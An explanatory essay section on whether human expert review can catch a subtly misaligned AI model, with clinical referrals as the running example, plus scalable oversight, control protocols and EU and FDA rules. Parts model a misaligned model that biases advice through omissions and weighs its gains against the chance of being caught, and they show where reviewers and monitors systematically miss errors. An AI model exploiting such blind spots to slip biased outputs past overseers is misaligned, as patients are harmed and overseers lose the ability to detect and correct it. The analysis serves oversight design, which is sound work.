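Findings about the reviewers should also apply to subtly misaligned models, because they don't depend on why the advice is wrong. A physician who doesn't know that a symptom calls for a referral won't notice that the plan omits one, whether the omission comes from bad data or misalignment. People also tend to leave a system's answer in place when changing it takes work. Vinas's experiments with meaningless labels suggest that experience may not correct misplaced trust.

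The catch rates are a much poorer guide to whether experts would notice a subtly misaligned model, because a slight bias in its advice could be far harder to see than the errors in those studies. Later checks like those in the Swedish clinics would also help less, because a missing referral, unlike a prescription for blood thinners, gives no other professional a reason to review the case.

A consistent error is easier to catch once someone has described it, because every reviewer can then look for it. Review could therefore work badly until someone discovers the error, and quite well afterwards.

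### The chance of catching at least one error

Suppose a reviewer catches each bad output with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of catching at least one of *n* bad outputs is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A reviewer who catches 60% of bad outputs has a 99% chance (1 − 0.4⁵) of catching at least one in five. By this calculation, even a mediocre reviewer would soon catch a misaligned model in an error.

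But reviewers can catch 60% of errors on average and still miss some types far more often than others. Suppose they catch 90% of errors in two-thirds of the types and none in the rest. The average is still 60%, but if a model repeats a single type of error, picked at random, there is a one-in-three chance that reviewers will catch none of its errors, however many it makes.

| Bad outputs | At least one caught in 5 | At least one caught in 50 |
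|---|---|---|
| The type of error varies at random | 99% | Almost 100% |
| One type repeats, picked at random | 67% | 67% |
| One type repeats, and reviewers never catch it | 0% | 0% |

If training has already removed the errors that people notice, the last row may be closer to the truth than the middle one.

Real catch rates do vary this much, but they are rarely zero. In Dissanayake's study, programmers fixed 75% of the defects in one task and 8% in another. At a catch rate of 8%, reviewers have a 34% chance of catching at least one of five bad outputs and a 98% chance of catching at least one of 50. A low catch rate is therefore much more useful than none when a model keeps producing bad outputs.

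That calculation assumes that each output has an independent 8% chance of being caught. The 8% could instead mean that one programmer in 12 knows the right test and the others never think of it. In that case, if the same person reviewed all 50 outputs, the chance of a catch would stay at about 8%. Giving each output to a different person would bring it back to 98%, which is a good reason to rotate reviewers, although rotation can't help with an error that everyone in the profession misses.

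False alarms create a further problem when bad outputs are rare. Suppose one output in 1,000 is bad, and reviewers catch 60% of bad outputs but also flag 10% of good ones. Out of 100,000 outputs:

- 100 are bad, and reviewers flag 60 of them.
- 99,900 are good, and reviewers flag 9,990 of them.

Only 60 of the 10,050 flags (0.6%) are real. If an investigator spends ten minutes on each flag, finding each real error takes about 28 hours. Investigating only the outputs that two independent reviewers both flag would raise the share of real flags to 3.5%, but would miss 64 of the 100 bad outputs. The investigator also has to recognise a real error after more than a hundred false alarms in a row.

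### Why one catch doesn't reveal a pattern

A doctor who adds a missing referral corrects one plan but has little reason to suspect that the model is systematically biased, because accurate models and good colleagues also omit referrals now and then. The doctor will probably move on to the next patient, and unless the software records the change, nobody else will learn of it.

Even a doctor who kept careful notes would struggle to notice the model's bias against referrals. Suppose each doctor makes 20 corrections a year that involve referrals. With an unbiased model, about half would add a referral and half would remove one. With the misaligned model, 12 of the 20 add one. An unbiased model would lead to 12 or more about a quarter of the time, so one doctor's records for the year aren't enough to show a bias. But if 50 doctors pool their records, 600 of their 1,000 corrections add a referral,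 and the probability of getting that many by chance is less than one in a billion.

Doctors may add referrals out of caution whichever model they use, so the hospital would want to compare its pooled corrections with those for another model. Pooled corrections also omit any errors that every doctor missed.

A hospital can detect a bias that reviewers miss by comparing the model's plans with plans that doctors write without it. Suppose doctors working alone refer 10% of patients with a certain complaint and the model recommends referring 8%. Among 100 patients in each group, that is a difference of two people, which could easily be chance. Among 10,000 in each group, it is a difference of 200, about five times what chance would typically produce. The comparison requires similar patients in both groups, and somebody has to think of counting referrals. Some doctors must also keep working without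 the model, because the decisions of those who use it will drift towards its advice.

### When experts and models fail on the same cases

How much a human check adds depends on whether the reviewer and the model tend to be wrong about the same patients. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, propose that hospitals measure this before they adopt a language model. Clinicians would diagnose a set of cases without AI, the model would diagnose the same cases, and evaluators would score both against a reference answer. The paper gives a hypothetical example of 1,000 cases:

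| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 845 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 15 |

The clinician is wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). The actual figure is 1.5%, about twice as high. The clinician is therefore least reliable when the hospital most needs a check, erring in 20% of the cases the model gets wrong compared with 9% of those it gets right.

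There are good reasons to expect some overlap between the cases that physicians and language models get wrong. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran a million tests on each of 27 independently written versions of a program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are harder than others, and so are some patients' cases. A language model may also learn physicians' misleading rules of thumb from the medical text it is trained on.

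*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives figures on how often AI systems and physicians get the same cases wrong. Five AI systems diagnosed 150 primary care cases, and all five got the same eight wrong. In seven of those eight, every physician who tried the case was wrong too. Some of the eight may have had a faulty reference answer, but most were probably difficult for everyone.

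The audit that Amoei and colleagues propose would need to be very large. They suggest rejecting a model if it and the clinicians are wrong together more than 1.2 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. At the error rates in the example, even a model whose errors were fully independent of the clinicians' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases, because smaller samples leave too much uncertainty. It would pass 60% of audits with 20,000 cases, but few hospitals could establish the right answer for that many patients. Amoei and colleagues know of no hospital that has published such an audit of its own cases.

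The result can also go out of date. Suppose an update cuts the model's errors from 75 to 45 per 1,000 cases, but the number that a clinician working alone would also make rises from 15 to 25. Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to repeat the audit after any major change, and to send disagreements between clinician and model to a second clinician who hasn't seen any discussion of either answer.

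The reference answer is the weak point in an audit of a misaligned model. If the experts who write it tend to forget the same referral that clinicians do, the audit will score the model's omission as correct. An audit can measure only the blind spots that clinicians don't share with the reference panel.

### Can imperfect review still protect people?

Review can be useful without catching every error, because one catch can be enough to start an investigation, and software is easier to investigate than a colleague. If a doctor reports that the model failed to recommend a referral, the hospital can give it 1,000 old cases with the same complaint and count how often it recommends one. The hospital can also change one detail at a time, such as the cost of the specialist, to see which details affect the recommendation.

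The prospect of discovery might also deter a model whose behaviour takes that risk into account. Let *g* be what such a model gains from a bad output that gets through, measured by its own goals, and *L* what it loses if a reviewer catches one. A bad output is worth the risk only if

$$(1-p)\,g > p\,L$$

At a catch rate of 5%, the risk of discovery deters the model if its loss from being caught is more than 19 times its gain from an error that goes uncaught. Being replaced could easily be that large a loss. At a catch rate of zero, no penalty is large enough. Deterrence also fails if nobody recognises the caught error as a sign of misalignment, because the model then loses nothing. It has no effect on a model like the one in the referral example, whose lean is an accident of training and doesn't depend on the chance of discovery. The medical experiments provide no evidence on deterrence,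 because researchers planted the errors and the chance of being caught couldn't affect them.

A hospital can strengthen ordinary review by having a panel thoroughly examine a random sample of outputs, whether or not a doctor has flagged them. If one output in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The hospital can also plant test errors to find out which types its doctors miss. If they miss all 20 planted errors of one type, their true catch rate for that type is probably below 14%, and the hospital needs another safeguard against it.

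A different AI model can provide one. In the study of 150 cases, at least one of the five systems was wrong in 80, but another system was right in 72 of those. Comparing their answers would therefore have flagged 90% of the cases where a system had failed. Wu and colleagues likewise found that teams of models from different companies did better than models reviewing their own company's work.

These additional checks may have the same blind spots as the doctors. In the earlier example, reviewers catch 90% of errors of two-thirds of the types and none of the rest, so they miss 40% overall. A second, independent check that also misses 40% would reduce the errors that get through to 16%, but one with the same blind spots would reduce them only to 34%.

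Shared blind spots are a particular concern with AI checkers, because developers train many models on similar text with similar methods. Amoei and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues of 2,133 written cases, in which models' errors differed more from physicians' errors than from other models' errors. This is a good reason to keep people among the reviewers even when the models are more accurate. Planted errors have a related limit, because their designers can include only the types they have thought of.

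### Supervising a model that knows more than the reviewer

Review becomes harder still if the model knows more than the expert who checks it. AI safety researchers call the search for ways to supervise such models scalable oversight. An influential early test by Bowman and colleagues (2022) used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. In this design, the model knows more than the person supervising it but less than an expert, who takes no part until the end. If the supervision method works, the non-expert should get results close to an expert's.

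*Confirmation bias* (2025) reports that people working with a model in Bowman's test answered questions better than either did alone, and that other researchers have found the benefit depends heavily on the task. The result shows that people can get useful knowledge from a model they can't fully check. It is weak evidence that they would notice a subtle bias in the model's answers, because a team can answer more questions correctly while still accepting most of the model's mistakes. The design also requires an expert who knows more than the model, and for some tasks there may soon be no such expert.

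Later researchers have looked for judgements that people can still make reliably. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) studies people who want a piece of software but lack the expertise to specify or check it fully. Evaluators review the software's requirements document instead of its finished code. The document is much easier to assess, and reviewing it separates misunderstandings about the user's wishes from ordinary programming mistakes. But a requirement missing from the document can be as hard to notice as a referral missing from a plan.

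*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) combines the partial knowledge of several experts. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has, but can say that it isn't heart disease. Suppose each case has *K* possible answers, and for each case an expert rules out one wrong answer at random. A right answer from the model never matches the one ruled out, while a wrong answer matches it once in every *K* − 1 cases. If *m* is the share of the model's answers that match, then

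$$\text{accuracy} = 1-(K-1)\,m$$

Suppose each question has four possible answers, an expert rules out one wrong answer, and the model's answer matches the ruled-out one in 10% of cases. The model is then right an estimated 70% of the time, even though no expert identified a right answer. This estimate depends on experts ruling out every wrong answer equally often, so it can fail for a model whose errors all lean in one direction. For example, if all the errors are false diagnoses of kidney disease and the panel has no kidney specialist to rule them out, none of the errors will match and the model will appear perfect.

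Another proposal is debate, in which AI systems argue for and against a claim and a person judges the arguments instead of the underlying task. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence for debate as mainly theoretical. Chanda's dermatology study gives some reason for caution. Physicians in it often gave up right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one, though they had no opposing system to point out the flaw. The survey reports better evidence for having people or models check each step of an answer, but mostly in mathematics and programming, where a step is often clearly right or wrong. According to the survey, it is too early to rank these methods for AI systems doing open-ended work.

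In 2023 Greenblatt and colleagues proposed control protocols, which are safeguards designed to hold even if a model deliberately tries to get around them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) reports that developers are beginning to apply such techniques to AI agents as the agents work, but that nobody has yet demonstrated a full argument that the techniques make a powerful, possibly misaligned model safe to use. The paper identifies no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production, and no research on how to extend human oversight to very large volumes of AI output.

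### What the law expects of reviewers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems and mentions automation bias by name. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
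- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or stop the system

When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. These logs could help a hospital look for patterns across many doctors, but only if they record what the doctors changed.

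These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The National Law Review counts medical devices among those products. The regulation also weakened a separate duty on AI literacy. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had enough of it, and now have to take measures to support its development.

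*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) notes that Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't require anyone to prevent it. The medical evidence suggests that awareness isn't enough, since wrong advice still misled physicians trained in using AI. The paper also argues that the law puts this duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the right ones. A provider controls the design of the software, but the hospital controls workload, staffing and training. Enforcement would also be difficult, because a regulator can't prove that a reviewer relied too much on a system without knowing what the right decision was.

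The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in final form in January, explains which programs are not regulated as medical devices. The guidance is not binding, and it is addressed to software makers, not physicians. To fall outside regulation, a program must meet four criteria, one of which is that it lets clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations.

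The FDA recommends that makers describe the program's method, data and test results in plain language, and flag missing or unusual information about the patient. It doesn't consider the criterion met when a decision is urgent, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the advice. The FDA would therefore regulate software that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble in the next 24 hours, but might not regulate software that predicts the long-term risk. None of these recommendations includes measuring how often clinicians catch errors. They also offer limited protection against a model that biases its advice by leaving things out, because a physician can review the whole basis for a recommendation and find it sound without learning what is missing.

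The FDA hasn't settled how to regulate devices built on generative AI, the technology behind language models. In August it issued a discussion paper asking for views on how to assess the devices' risks, test them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026) supports the paper's approach of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The agency received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and physicians want developers to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that developers are best equipped to evaluate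 them.
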